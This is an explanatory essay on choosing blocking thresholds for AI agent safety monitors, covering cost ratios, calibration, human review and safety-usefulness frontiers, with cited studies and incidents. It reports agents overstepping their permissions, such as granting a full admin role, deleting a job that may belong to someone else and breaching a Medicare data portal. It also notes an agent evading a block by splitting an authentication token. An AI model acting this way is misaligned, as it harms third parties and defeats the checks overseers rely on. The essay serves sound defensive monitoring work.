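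How soon the safeguard acts matters a great deal. In another incident that auto mode stopped at Anthropic, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control. Such a role does no damage until someone misuses it, so a daily permissions check might have caught it in time. A check months later offers much less protection. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

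A control's errors may hurt people who didn't choose it. When a user told an agent to "cancel my job", the agent looked for the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Anthropic notes that the job could have belonged to someone else. Some users are already more careful when an agent's actions affect other people. Zhou runs auto mode for coding but checks each comment by hand when the agent reviews other people's code. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. These habits may not be typical, because Vorwerck interviewed only a few people at companies that Anthropic presents as successful customers.

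### Grading severity from 0 to 10

Anthropic has tried to put harm on a single scale. A model scored the harm in each session that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file; 7 means damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database; and 10 means irreversible harm across the company, such as leaking all its source code. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could leave out harm that users had requested.

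Anthropic found unrequested harm of severity 7 or above in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level the company tested. But the model graded only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data.

The percentages therefore don't even show which mode has more serious harm in ordinary use. Suppose the pipeline flags 1,000 of every 100,000 manually approved sessions. At 6.3%, 63 of those contain serious harm. If it also flags 1,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, 24 of those contain serious harm. But if it flags about 2,600 auto mode sessions, about 63 do, the same as with manual approval.

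Users also choose the mode to suit the work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manually approved sessions include more work in which a mistake can reach severity 7, and part of the gap comes from the tasks rather than the mode. But auto mode lets agents work longer, which gives them more opportunities to do harm in each session. The comparison is reasonable evidence that serious harm occurs in both modes, but weak evidence of how much harm auto mode prevents. The controlled study with paid testers is better evidence of that because it compared auto mode and people on the same dangerous commands.

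A team also can't average severity grades and use the result in a cost ratio, because an action graded 10 may be thousands of times as costly as one graded 5. It has to assign an amount to each grade first. Suppose that out of 100 misses, 95 overwrite scratch files and lose five minutes each, while five delete production data and lose 40 hours each. The average loss is about 125 minutes, and the five serious misses account for 96% of the total. Leaving out one of those five would lower the average by almost a fifth, so a short incident log can give a badly wrong figure. An average of past incidents is no guide to the cost of catastrophic harm, which may never have occurred in the log.

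### Average and marginal costs

The average cost of an error, even when correct, can mislead a team that is deciding whether to make a control stricter. The average covers all the errors the control makes now, but the decision affects only the errors that the stricter setting would add or remove, and the cost of those is called the marginal cost.

Suppose a control misses ten harmful actions a year. One takes up 5,100 minutes of staff time and the other nine take up 100 minutes each, so the average is 600. A stricter setting would catch three more of the 100-minute actions but add 100 false positives that take five minutes each. It would save 300 minutes and use 500, for a net loss of 200. Valuing the three extra catches at the average would put the savings at 1,800 minutes and make the stricter setting wrongly appear worthwhile.

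Most of the attacks that OpenAI's reviewer missed were ones it had rated as not serious enough to deny, so lowering the threshold would mostly catch more of those. But a monitor may also rate a well-disguised leak as harmless when the leak would do great damage. The team has to look at examples near the threshold to find out which errors a change would affect.

False positives have marginal costs too. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, Claude Code's monitor would wrongly block 20 of about 5,000 benign commands on average. In a session that long, the first 19 false blocks might take a minute each, while the twentieth triggers the limit and takes ten. The average is 1.45 minutes, but a slight tightening that pushes more sessions over the limit would add far more than that per extra block. Neither figure should include the cost of running the monitor, because every check uses computing time whether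 its verdict is right or wrong. That cost matters when a team decides what to check, but not when it prices an error.

### When outsiders bear the harm

In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The breach therefore can't be used to estimate the miss rate of a deployed monitor, but it shows that when an agent's harmful action goes through, the harm can fall on an organization other than the one running the agent.

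The harm was small, judged by the data alone. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the material "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government still closed the portal, which was popular with researchers, and moved its data to more secure systems.

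Late detection added to the harm. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs, but did not notify the government until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody read the message until the next day. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, then spent days investigating, with some working overnight. ABC News reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing almost two weeks after the email.

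The consequences spread well beyond the agency. The government set up a taskforce, commissioned a review and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It now plans a regulator that could impose large penalties on AI companies. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct implications as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

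Only part of this should be attributed to one agent's action. The portal was already vulnerable, so Services Australia would have had to repair it no matter who found the flaw, and the repair may have prevented a worse breach. Some of the new rules may also have been coming anyway. The investigation and the researchers' loss of access are easier to attribute to the breach.

The breach had consequences for OpenAI as well. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force. But OpenAI faced these consequences only because it found and disclosed the breach. Australia's security agencies had not detected it, so without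 its own review OpenAI might have faced none of them.

### Private and total cost

The private cost of an error is what the operator bears, and the total cost is what everyone affected bears, including the operator. R, the ratio of a miss's cost to a false positive's, can differ greatly between the two. Suppose a false positive takes five minutes of the operator's time, while a miss takes 500 minutes of the operator's time and 4,500 of outsiders'. R is then 500 / 5, or 100, on private costs and 5,000 / 5, or 1,000, on total costs.

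False positives can hurt outsiders too. If each one also delays a customer by five minutes, the total loss is ten minutes and the total ratio falls to 500. A team that counts outsiders' losses from misses but not from blocked work will set R too high.

Compensation and fines narrow the gap by moving costs to the operator. If the operator had to repay outsiders in full after every miss, its private cost would rise from 500 to 5,000 minutes. The total would stay at 5,000 because the payment only changes who bears the loss, so a team that added the compensation to the harm would count the same loss twice. If outsiders trace only one miss in ten back to the operator, the expected compensation is 450 minutes and the private cost is 950. The operator's ratio is then 190, still well below the ratio of 500 based on everyone's losses.

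## From a cost ratio to a blocking threshold

Many monitors can give a probability that an action is harmful instead of a plain yes or no. The control should block an action when that probability is at or above a threshold. A team can calculate the threshold from the cost ratio R, which is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false positive. The calculation takes R as given, since R has to come from the people who bear the costs.

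### Deriving the rule

Write p for the probability that an action is harmful, C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a miss. Allowing the action is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of allowing it is p × C_FN. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is benign, so the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking costs no more than allowing when:

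(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Dividing both sides by C_FP gives 1 − p ≤ p × R, and solving for p gives the rule:

block when p ≥ 1 / (1 + R)

| R | Threshold | Benign actions per harmful one at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |

At R = 1,000 the control should block an action that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Similarly, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. The last column of the table describes only borderline actions. Actions with higher scores are more often harmful, so the share of all blocks that are mistaken is lower than the figure in that column.

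If one run in 10,000 is rogue, the StepShield monitor raises about 590 false alarms for each true one. Under the rule, accepting those false alarms is worthwhile only if missing a rogue run costs at least about 590 times as much as wrongly blocking a clean one.

### What the rule assumes

The simple rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan derives a more general threshold with a cost for each of the four outcomes. With C_TN for the cost of a correct pass and C_TP for the cost of a correct block, it is:

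threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP)

A correct block usually causes some disruption too, because the agent still has to find another way to do its task. If a block causes the same disruption whether or not the action was harmful, the threshold becomes 1/R, which is 10% instead of 9.1% at R = 10 and nearly the same as before at R = 1,000. The formula fails if a correct decision costs more than the corresponding error. For example, if ending an overnight session to save a scratch file costs more than losing the file, the control should never block actions that threaten the file, whatever probability of harm the monitor reports.

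All four costs also need to be measured from the same baseline. If a team counts five minutes lost when the control blocks a benign command and five minutes gained when it allows one, it counts the same five minutes twice. The difference between the two outcomes becomes ten minutes instead of five, which halves R. Elkan found a related error in the cost table of a published loan dataset. The table counted the profit a bank loses by refusing a good customer as a cost, but left out the profit it makes by accepting one. This error happens to leave the threshold unchanged, but it distorts the totals. In Elkan's example, the results for two groups of four customers should differ by 8 units, but the difference calculated from the table is 6.

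The rule also assumes that the costs are known. If a team is unsure of them, it should average the costs, not the thresholds. For example, if a false positive costs 1 and a miss is equally likely to cost 10 or 1,000, the expected cost of a miss is 505 and the threshold is about 0.2%. Averaging the two separate thresholds would give 4.6%, and the control would allow many actions that it should block. If the monitor can distinguish low-cost misses from high-cost ones, the team can instead set a threshold for each level of severity.

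Finally, the rule assumes that a block prevents the harm. An agent may get around a block, as OpenAI's agent did when it split an authentication token into fragments. If blocking prevents the harm only a fraction e of the time, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + e × R). At R = 100, the threshold is 2% instead of 1% if a block works half the time.

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this last assumption can matter. In its experiment, agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation, and an overseer could let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert or quit. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% and quitting in 48%, because the expert could rescue some tasks but not others. No threshold on the risk of failure could separate the two groups. When the researchers trained the same predictor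 to estimate how well the expert would do instead of how likely the agent was to fail, the average loss compared with the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. The experiment concerns failed tasks, not harmful actions, but the same problem arises for a safety control whenever blocking helps in some cases and not in others.

### Calibration

The threshold works only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often actions are harmful. For example, 10% of the actions it scores at 10% should be harmful.

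Language models often fail this test. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked six general-purpose models whether to flag items from seven safety benchmarks, and all six were overconfident. For the five models in the main ranking, the calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) ranged from 12.7 to 36.8 percentage points. Hu then applied temperature scaling, which converts each probability to log-odds, divides the result by one number fitted to the model, and converts it back. This cut the error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

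Hu's correction left every decision unchanged because the models flagged items at 50%, and the correction moves probabilities towards 50% but never across it. With a lower threshold, it would change decisions. If the fitted number were 3, a stated probability of 1% would become about 18%. A team with R = 10 should block that action, but would allow it if it used the uncorrected 1%.

An error of a given size in a monitor's probabilities matters more when the threshold is low. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in the probabilities. A monitor that puts every probability one percentage point too low behaves as if its threshold were one point higher. This hardly matters at R = 1, but at R = 100 it doubles the effective threshold from about 1% to 2%, which is the right setting for an R of about 49.

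A monitor can be well calibrated and still be bad at telling harmful actions from benign ones. If it gave every action the base rate of harm as its score, it would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell them apart. In Hu's ranking, the model with the lowest calibration error, OLMo-2-7B, also missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any other model.

A monitor can also lose its calibration when it moves from a test set to live traffic, because harm is much rarer there. Elkan shows how to correct for this, provided that the harmful cases and the benign cases each stay similar and only their proportions change. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the correction is:

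new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

Suppose a team calibrates a monitor on a test set in which half of the actions are harmful, then uses it where only one action in 1,000 is harmful. A score of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that an action is harmful. The correction divides these odds by 999, so the true probability of harm is only about 0.9%. At R = 100, the control should allow the action. Without the correction, the control would block every action that scored 1% or more, including some with a true probability of harm near one in 100,000.

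Low thresholds are also hard to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the actions in a group are harmful, a team would have to examine about 3,000 of them and find none harmful.

If a monitor ranks actions well but its probabilities are inaccurate, the team can choose a cut-off on the raw score instead. It weights a labelled set to match the base rate in live traffic, adds up the cost of the errors at each possible cut-off, and picks the cut-off with the lowest total. Elkan recommends finding the cut-off by trial for a type of classifier whose probabilities are usually too extreme.

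But a cut-off chosen on one set of cases may not hold on another. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether an agent will follow an attacker's instructions. Cut-offs intended to give false alarms on at most 10% of tasks gave them on 18.7% to 20.0% of new tasks. Gao calculates that supporting a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent benign tasks. The same formula gives 29 for a 10% limit. One of the tests had only 23, so Gao's procedure did not set a cut-off.

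### When to ask a person

Many controls can also hold an action and ask a person, much as a doctor can order a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the doctor's choice, one between withholding treatment and testing, and one between testing and treating at once. A safety control likewise needs one threshold between allowing and asking, and another between asking and blocking.

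Let r be the cost of one review and q the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. Assume for now that the reviewer approves every benign action. The expected costs are then:

- allow: p × C_FN
- block: (1 − p) × C_FP
- ask: r + p × (1 − q) × C_FN

Asking always incurs the cost of the review, and it still lets through the harmful actions that the reviewer misses. Comparing asking with each alternative gives the two thresholds:

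- asking beats allowing when p > r / (q × C_FN)
- asking beats blocking when p < (C_FP − r) / (C_FP + (1 − q) × C_FN)

Suppose a false positive costs 1, a miss costs 1,000 and a review costs 0.2, and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions. Asking the reviewer then has the lowest expected cost when the probability that an action is harmful is between about 0.02% and 0.8%. The control should allow actions below that range and block those above it. The table gives the expected cost of each option at four probabilities.

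| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Ask, q = 0.9 | Ask, q = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| 0.3% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.79 |
| 2% | 20.00 | 0.98 | 2.20 | 17.48 |

The last column uses 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the paid testers stopped in Anthropic's August 2026 study. At that catch rate, asking is better than allowing only when the probability of danger is above 0.15%, and better than blocking only when it is below 0.09%. No probability meets both conditions, so asking is never the best option.

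For asking to be best at any probability, the catch rate has to satisfy:

q > (r / C_FP) × (1 + 1/R)

When R is large, the catch rate must therefore exceed the cost of a review divided by the cost of a false positive. Here the minimum is just over 20%. If a review took a tenth of the time that a false positive wastes, even the testers' 13.6% catch rate would be enough, but only for a narrow range of actions.

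The upper threshold depends heavily on how often the reviewer misses harmful actions. With a perfect reviewer, asking would be better than blocking up to an 80% probability of harm. If the reviewer misses one harmful action in ten, that limit falls to 0.8%, because each miss costs 1,000. Reviewers also reject some benign actions, and if this one rejected 10% of them, asking would be best between about 0.03% and 0.7%. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of harmful actions as the control asks more often, so a team should measure the catch rate at the number of requests it expects to send.

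### Telling the monitor about the costs

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a team that uses a language model as its monitor puts the costs in the prompt and lets the model decide, instead of calculating a threshold. A change in costs should move the threshold but not the probability. If a code change has a 20% chance of being faulty, it still has a 20% chance after someone decides that faulty changes are ten times as costly.

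The researchers took 360 issues from public software projects. Each issue had two proposed fixes, or patches, one that had passed a set of automated tests and one that had failed. Four AI reviewers (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex) gave 15,792 responses about these 720 patches. The reviewers saw the issue, the patch and the surrounding code, but could not run anything.

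In the main comparison, each reviewer judged the same 400 patches under two prompts, giving a probability of failure and a decision each time. One prompt set equal costs for accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one, and stated a rejection threshold of 50%. The other made accepting a bad patch ten times as costly as rejecting a good one, and stated the matching threshold of 9.1%. Everything else was identical, including the warning or all-clear from a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

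The reviewers' probabilities shifted by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Their decisions under the high-cost prompt were worse than rejecting every patch. The table shows the average loss per issue, where accepting the bad patch counts as 10 and rejecting the good one counts as 1. Rejecting both therefore gives a loss of 1.

| Reviewer | Average shift (points) | Shift beyond repeat calls (95% interval) | Loss from the reviewer's own decisions | Loss with equal-cost probabilities and the threshold applied in code |
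|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.8 | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) | 2.550 | 1.130 |
| Grok | 13.6 | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) | 1.365 | 1.000 |
| Mistral | 16.9 | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) | 2.480 | 1.010 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.3 | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) | 3.740 | 1.080 |

The first column overstates the effect of the costs, because a model may give a different number when it receives the same prompt twice. Kudum and colleagues measured this variation by repeating identical prompts on 40 cases per reviewer, then compared it with the shift caused by changing the costs in a smaller controlled set. DeepSeek's answers moved by 15.4 points between identical calls and by 17.4 when the costs changed, and the difference of 2.0 points is too small to distinguish from chance. The other three reviewers' answers moved more when the costs changed than between identical calls, but only by about four to seven points.

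In the controlled set, DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.5 lowered their estimates by about 7 to 10 points on average when the penalty for accepting a bad patch rose. This made them more likely to accept patches when they should have become stricter. Grok's estimates moved up and down about equally. GPT-5.5's loss of 3.74 implies that it accepted between 27% and 37% of the bad patches.

Most of these losses did not come from ignoring the threshold. Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 made the decision implied by their own stated probability in 88% to 98% of cases, and DeepSeek did so in 74%. One clue to what went wrong is that, when the second model gave the all-clear, Mistral's estimate exactly matched the printed threshold in 37 of 80 cases. It never gave that number when the prompt did not contain it. Mistral may have copied the number, or it may have first chosen to reject the patch and then produced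 a probability to match. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether the cost or the printed threshold caused the shift, because the two always changed together.

Earlier experiments in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a different failure. Models could answer or skip hard questions, and the penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100. Their average confidence barely changed, and they almost never skipped a question. The two results are compatible, because an average can stay stable while individual cases change a lot, as happened with Grok. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that stating the costs helped some models. When an error cost four times as much as referring the case to a person, telling GPT-5-mini this raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned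 for longer. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, stating the costs without extra reasoning made almost no difference.

A model given no cost ratio still has its own threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded when they chose to act on it. GPT-5-mini acted at least half the time once the accuracy reached about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only at about 91%. Those choices correspond to cost ratios of roughly 2 and 11, so a team that replaces one model with another, even from the same family, may change its cost ratio without noticing.

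More capable models may handle costs better. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) presented models with the same decisions framed as probability thresholds, error costs and bets. Stronger models came closer to acting on one underlying belief with a consistent threshold. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models, which contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of decisions when asked for a direct answer. Training on worked examples reduced these errors. But capability alone does not guarantee good decisions. Of Kudum's four reviewers, GPT-5.5 gave the best probabilities when shown no costs but made the worst decisions when shown high ones.

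### Keeping the costs out of the prompt

Kudum and colleagues suggest that the reviewer estimate the probability of failure without seeing any costs, and that ordinary code apply the threshold. The last column of the table above shows a partial test of this, in which code applied the 9.1% threshold to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt. The loss fell for all four reviewers.

The researchers also built a full pipeline. In its prompt, they requested only the probability of failure, not a decision, and gave no costs or threshold. The code corrected each reviewer's probabilities using 160 separate issues, combined them with the second model's score and applied the threshold. At equal costs, the pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of the patches and had a loss of 0.69 to 0.85, compared with 1 for rejecting everything.

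That is only a modest gain over asking the reviewer to decide. At equal costs, the single prompt had losses of 0.71 to 0.97. The pipeline did much better for DeepSeek (a loss of 0.80 against 0.97), slightly better for GPT-5.5 and slightly worse for the other two. The pipeline's main practical advantage is that a team can change R without asking the model again and check the probabilities separately from the decision.

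Applying the threshold in code cannot correct poor probabilities. Wang and colleagues applied it to the confidence that ten models stated on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions. This improved every model's score when the penalties were high, but all ten still scored below zero, the score for skipping every question.

### Weak monitors and high cost ratios

At a cost ratio of 10 to 1, Kudum's pipeline accepted none of the 400 test patches, whichever reviewer it used. Neither the reviewers nor the second model could tell good patches from bad ones well enough. The second model flagged 54.5% of the bad patches and 35% of the good ones. Half of all the patches were bad, so 41% of those it did not flag were still bad, well above the 9.1% threshold. For that share to fall below the threshold, good patches would have to go unflagged at more than ten times the rate of bad ones, but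 the rate was only 1.4 times as high. The pipeline used the second model's full score, which holds more information than a yes or no, but even that did not separate good patches from bad ones well enough.

The result also depends on the high share of bad patches. If only 10% of patches were bad and the second model's error rates stayed the same, a patch it cleared would have a 7% chance of being bad and a patch it flagged would have a 15% chance. At 10 to 1, the control should then accept cleared patches and reject flagged ones, so the same weak model would be useful.

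For any monitor that gives a yes or no, there is a range of cost ratios in which following its verdicts is the cheapest policy. With b for the base rate, the limits are:

- lower limit = (1 − b) × false positive rate / (b × recall)
- upper limit = (1 − b) × (1 − false positive rate) / (b × false negative rate)

The lower limit is the number of benign actions per harmful one among the actions the monitor flags, and the upper limit is the same ratio among the actions it passes. If R is below the lower limit, even the flagged actions are not worth blocking. If R is above the upper limit, even the passed actions are too risky to allow.

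| Monitor | Base rate | Range of R in which to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Kudum's second model | 50% | 0.64 to 1.4 |
| Kudum's second model | 10% | 5.8 to 13 |
| StepShield's GPT-4.1-mini | 1 in 10,000 | 590 to about 205,000 |
| Claude Code's monitor, at Anthropic's error rates | 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 to about 5,900 |

All the base rates are assumptions except the 50% in Kudum's test set, and StepShield's upper limit is rough because it is based on about five missed runs. The base rate moves the range up or down, while the monitor's quality determines its width. For Kudum's second model, the upper limit is about twice the lower one at any base rate. For Claude Code's monitor, it is about 1,200 times the lower one, so a team could be wrong about R by a factor of ten and often still make the right choice.

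*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a control for coding agents. Turan labelled 125 actions, two thirds of them risky, and treated allowing the most dangerous kind as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. When Claude Haiku scored the actions, the best setting under that weighting sent almost all of them to a person. With the stronger Claude Sonnet, the control could safely allow a few. Turan chose hard cases, so ordinary traffic would be easier to sort.

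If the rule implies blocking every action, a team can give the monitor better evidence, as Wu and colleagues did by adding a report of what each command did in a trial run. It can also send doubtful actions to a person, if that person catches enough of the harmful ones, or reduce the harm from misses. In the example of the deleted branch, better backups would lower R by a factor of four without any change to the monitor. Lowering the estimate of R just to avoid blocking everything would hide the risk.

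## The frontier between usefulness and safety

A cost ratio determines one threshold, but a team may have to compare several settings or monitors before anyone has agreed on R. To compare them, the team can plot each setting as a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the share of benign actions that the control allows, a measure of usefulness. The vertical axis shows the share of harmful actions that it catches, a measure of safety. A control that blocks nothing is at the bottom right, and one that blocks everything is at the top left. Tightening the threshold traces a curve from the first corner to the second. A better monitor's curve lies closer to the top right, where a perfect monitor would be.

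Statisticians usually put the false positive rate on the horizontal axis instead, which gives a mirror image called the ROC curve, and the area under that curve is the AUROC. AI control research, which studies how to get useful work from AI models that may be untrustworthy, compares monitored setups on the same two axes of safety and usefulness, as in *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control* (2026).

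### Dominated settings

One setting dominates another if it does better on usefulness or safety and at least as well on the other. No team should use a dominated setting, however it weighs false positives against false negatives. The frontier consists of the settings that no other setting dominates.

Some of the remaining settings are never worth choosing. Suppose setting A has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 60%, B has 5% and 70%, and C has 9% and 90%. None of the three dominates another. But a control that applied A to a random half of its actions and C to the other half would have a false positive rate of 5% and a recall of 75%, which beats B. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, therefore keep only the settings on the convex hull, the outline a string would make if stretched around all the points. They prove that, for any error costs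 and any base rate, at least one setting on the hull has an expected cost no higher than that of any other available setting.

### The slope and the exchange rate

To choose between the remaining settings, a team needs the cost of each. Measured in false positives, the expected cost per checked action is:

(1 − b) × false positive rate + b × R × false negative rate

where b is the base rate. A stricter setting raises the first term and lowers the second. The change is worthwhile if:

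gain in recall / rise in false positive rate > (1 − b) / (b × R)

The left side is the slope of the frontier between the two settings. The right side is an exchange rate, the smallest gain in recall that justifies a one-point increase in the false positive rate. The frontier gets flatter as a control gets stricter, because the control catches the easiest cases first, so the best setting is where the slope has fallen to the exchange rate. If the control has only a few settings, the best is the strictest one whose step from the previous setting is steeper than the exchange rate.

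For a calibrated monitor, this rule gives the same setting as the threshold of 1 / (1 + R). The rule also works for a monitor whose probabilities may be unreliable, because the slope can be calculated from error rates alone.

In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) give a small example from network security. Their detector has five settings, with error rates similar to those of a Columbia University system tested in a 1998 US military evaluation. In that evaluation, 43 of 660,000 network sessions were intrusions, a base rate of about one in 15,000. The last two columns of the table follow from the detector's error rates and this base rate.

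| Setting | False positives per 100,000 benign sessions | Recall | Slope of the step from the row above | Step is worthwhile if R is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | 0% | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 60% | 30,000 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 66% | 2,000 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 7 | 68% | 1,000 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 70% | 667 | 23 |
| 5 | 15 | 72% | 400 | 38 |
| Always respond | 100,000 | 100% | 0.28 | about 55,000 |

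Ulvila and Gaffney assume that a missed intrusion is 500 times as bad as a false positive, which makes the exchange rate about 31. Every step down to setting 5 has a slope above 31, and the step from there to treating all sessions as intrusions is much flatter, so setting 5 is best. Its expected loss per session is equivalent to 0.009 false positives, compared with 0.033 with no detector.

The table also shows how precisely the team needs to know R. Any value between 38 and about 55,000 leads to setting 5, so people who disagree about whether a miss is 100 or 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm can still agree on the setting. If their estimates run from 5 to 50, the disagreement does affect the setting, but the choice between settings 1 and 5 changes recall by only 12 points. Whenever costs are uncertain, Provost and Fawcett recommend working out the range of possible exchange rates and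 checking how much of the frontier it covers.

Only the part of the frontier near the exchange rate matters, so a measure that averages over the whole curve can mislead. One probe that Gao tested had an AUROC of 0.92 when scored run by run. With its cut-off set to allow false alarms on at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent acted unsafely. In a separate test, on predicting whether a model would refuse a request, Gao retrained a probe to concentrate on false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell slightly, but its recall under a 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. Under a 5% limit, the same approach reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

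### The price implied by a setting

A team can also run the calculation in reverse, comparing a chosen setting with its alternatives to find the cost ratios at which that setting would have had the lowest total cost.

Take the two operating points that Anthropic published for Claude Code's monitor. The first stage alone has a false positive rate of 8.5% and misses 6.6% of overeager actions. The full pipeline, which Anthropic uses, has rates of 0.4% and 17%. It saves 8.1 points of false positive rate and gives up 10.4 points of recall, so it is cheaper than the first stage alone only if:

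(1 − b) × 0.081 > b × R × 0.104, or R < 0.78 × (1 − b) / b

The lower limit on R is the same as before, from comparing the pipeline with no control:

b × R × 0.83 > (1 − b) × 0.004, or R > 0.0048 × (1 − b) / b

The table adds a fourth policy, blocking everything, and gives the range of R in which each policy is cheapest.

| Cheapest policy | R, if one action in 1,000 is harmful | R, if one action in 10,000 is harmful |
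|---|---|---|
| No control | below 4.8 | below 48 |
| Full pipeline | 4.8 to 780 | 48 to 7,800 |
| First stage alone | 780 to about 14,000 | 7,800 to about 140,000 |
| Block everything | above about 14,000 | above about 140,000 |

If a false block wastes one minute of someone's time and one action in 10,000 is harmful, the full pipeline is the right choice when an average miss does damage equivalent to between 48 minutes and 130 hours of lost time. That range covers a lot of ordinary damage to software projects, but not the loss of a company's main database, for which the first stage alone would lose less time overall despite blocking one benign action in 12. Anthropic likewise does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

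These ranges are rough because the two error rates come from different test sets. The calculation also ignores computing cost, which is higher for the full pipeline. The 10.4-point difference in misses is about five of the 52 overeager actions in the test. If the difference were three actions, the upper limit at one in 10,000 would be about 14,000 instead of 7,800. If it were eight, the limit would be about 5,300.

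The best choice also depends on the kind of harm. On Anthropic's synthetic data leaks, adding the second stage raised the miss rate only from 1.8% to 5.7%. If one action in 10,000 were such a leak, the two-stage pipeline would be the best choice at cost ratios from about 42 to 21,000. Some of those ratios would justify using the stricter first stage alone against overeager actions.

The weights a team gives to error rates can differ greatly from how bad those weights make each individual error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose the threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates, and ordinary prompts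 far outnumber attacks, they can treat a miss as much worse than a false alarm even though the false positive weight is ten times larger. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, then in every 10,000 prompts, one percentage point of false positive rate adds about 100 false alarms, while ten points of miss rate add an average of 0.1 missed attacks. The weights treat these as equally bad, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. At one attack in 1,000 prompts, the ratio is about 100.

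### Moving along the frontier or shifting it

Changing a control's threshold moves it along its frontier, reducing one type of error but increasing the other. A better monitor can shift the whole frontier outward, so that the control catches more harm at the same false positive rate. Telling these two changes apart requires knowing both error rates.

Comparing monitors at the same false positive rate separates the quality of the monitor from the choice of threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compared monitors that watch a language model solve mathematics problems and raise an alarm if the solution is going wrong. One used a separate model trained to check each step, and the other used the solver's own confidence in the words it wrote, which takes almost no extra computation to collect. When each raised false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, the separate checker caught more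 than 90% of the wrong ones and the confidence monitor caught about half.

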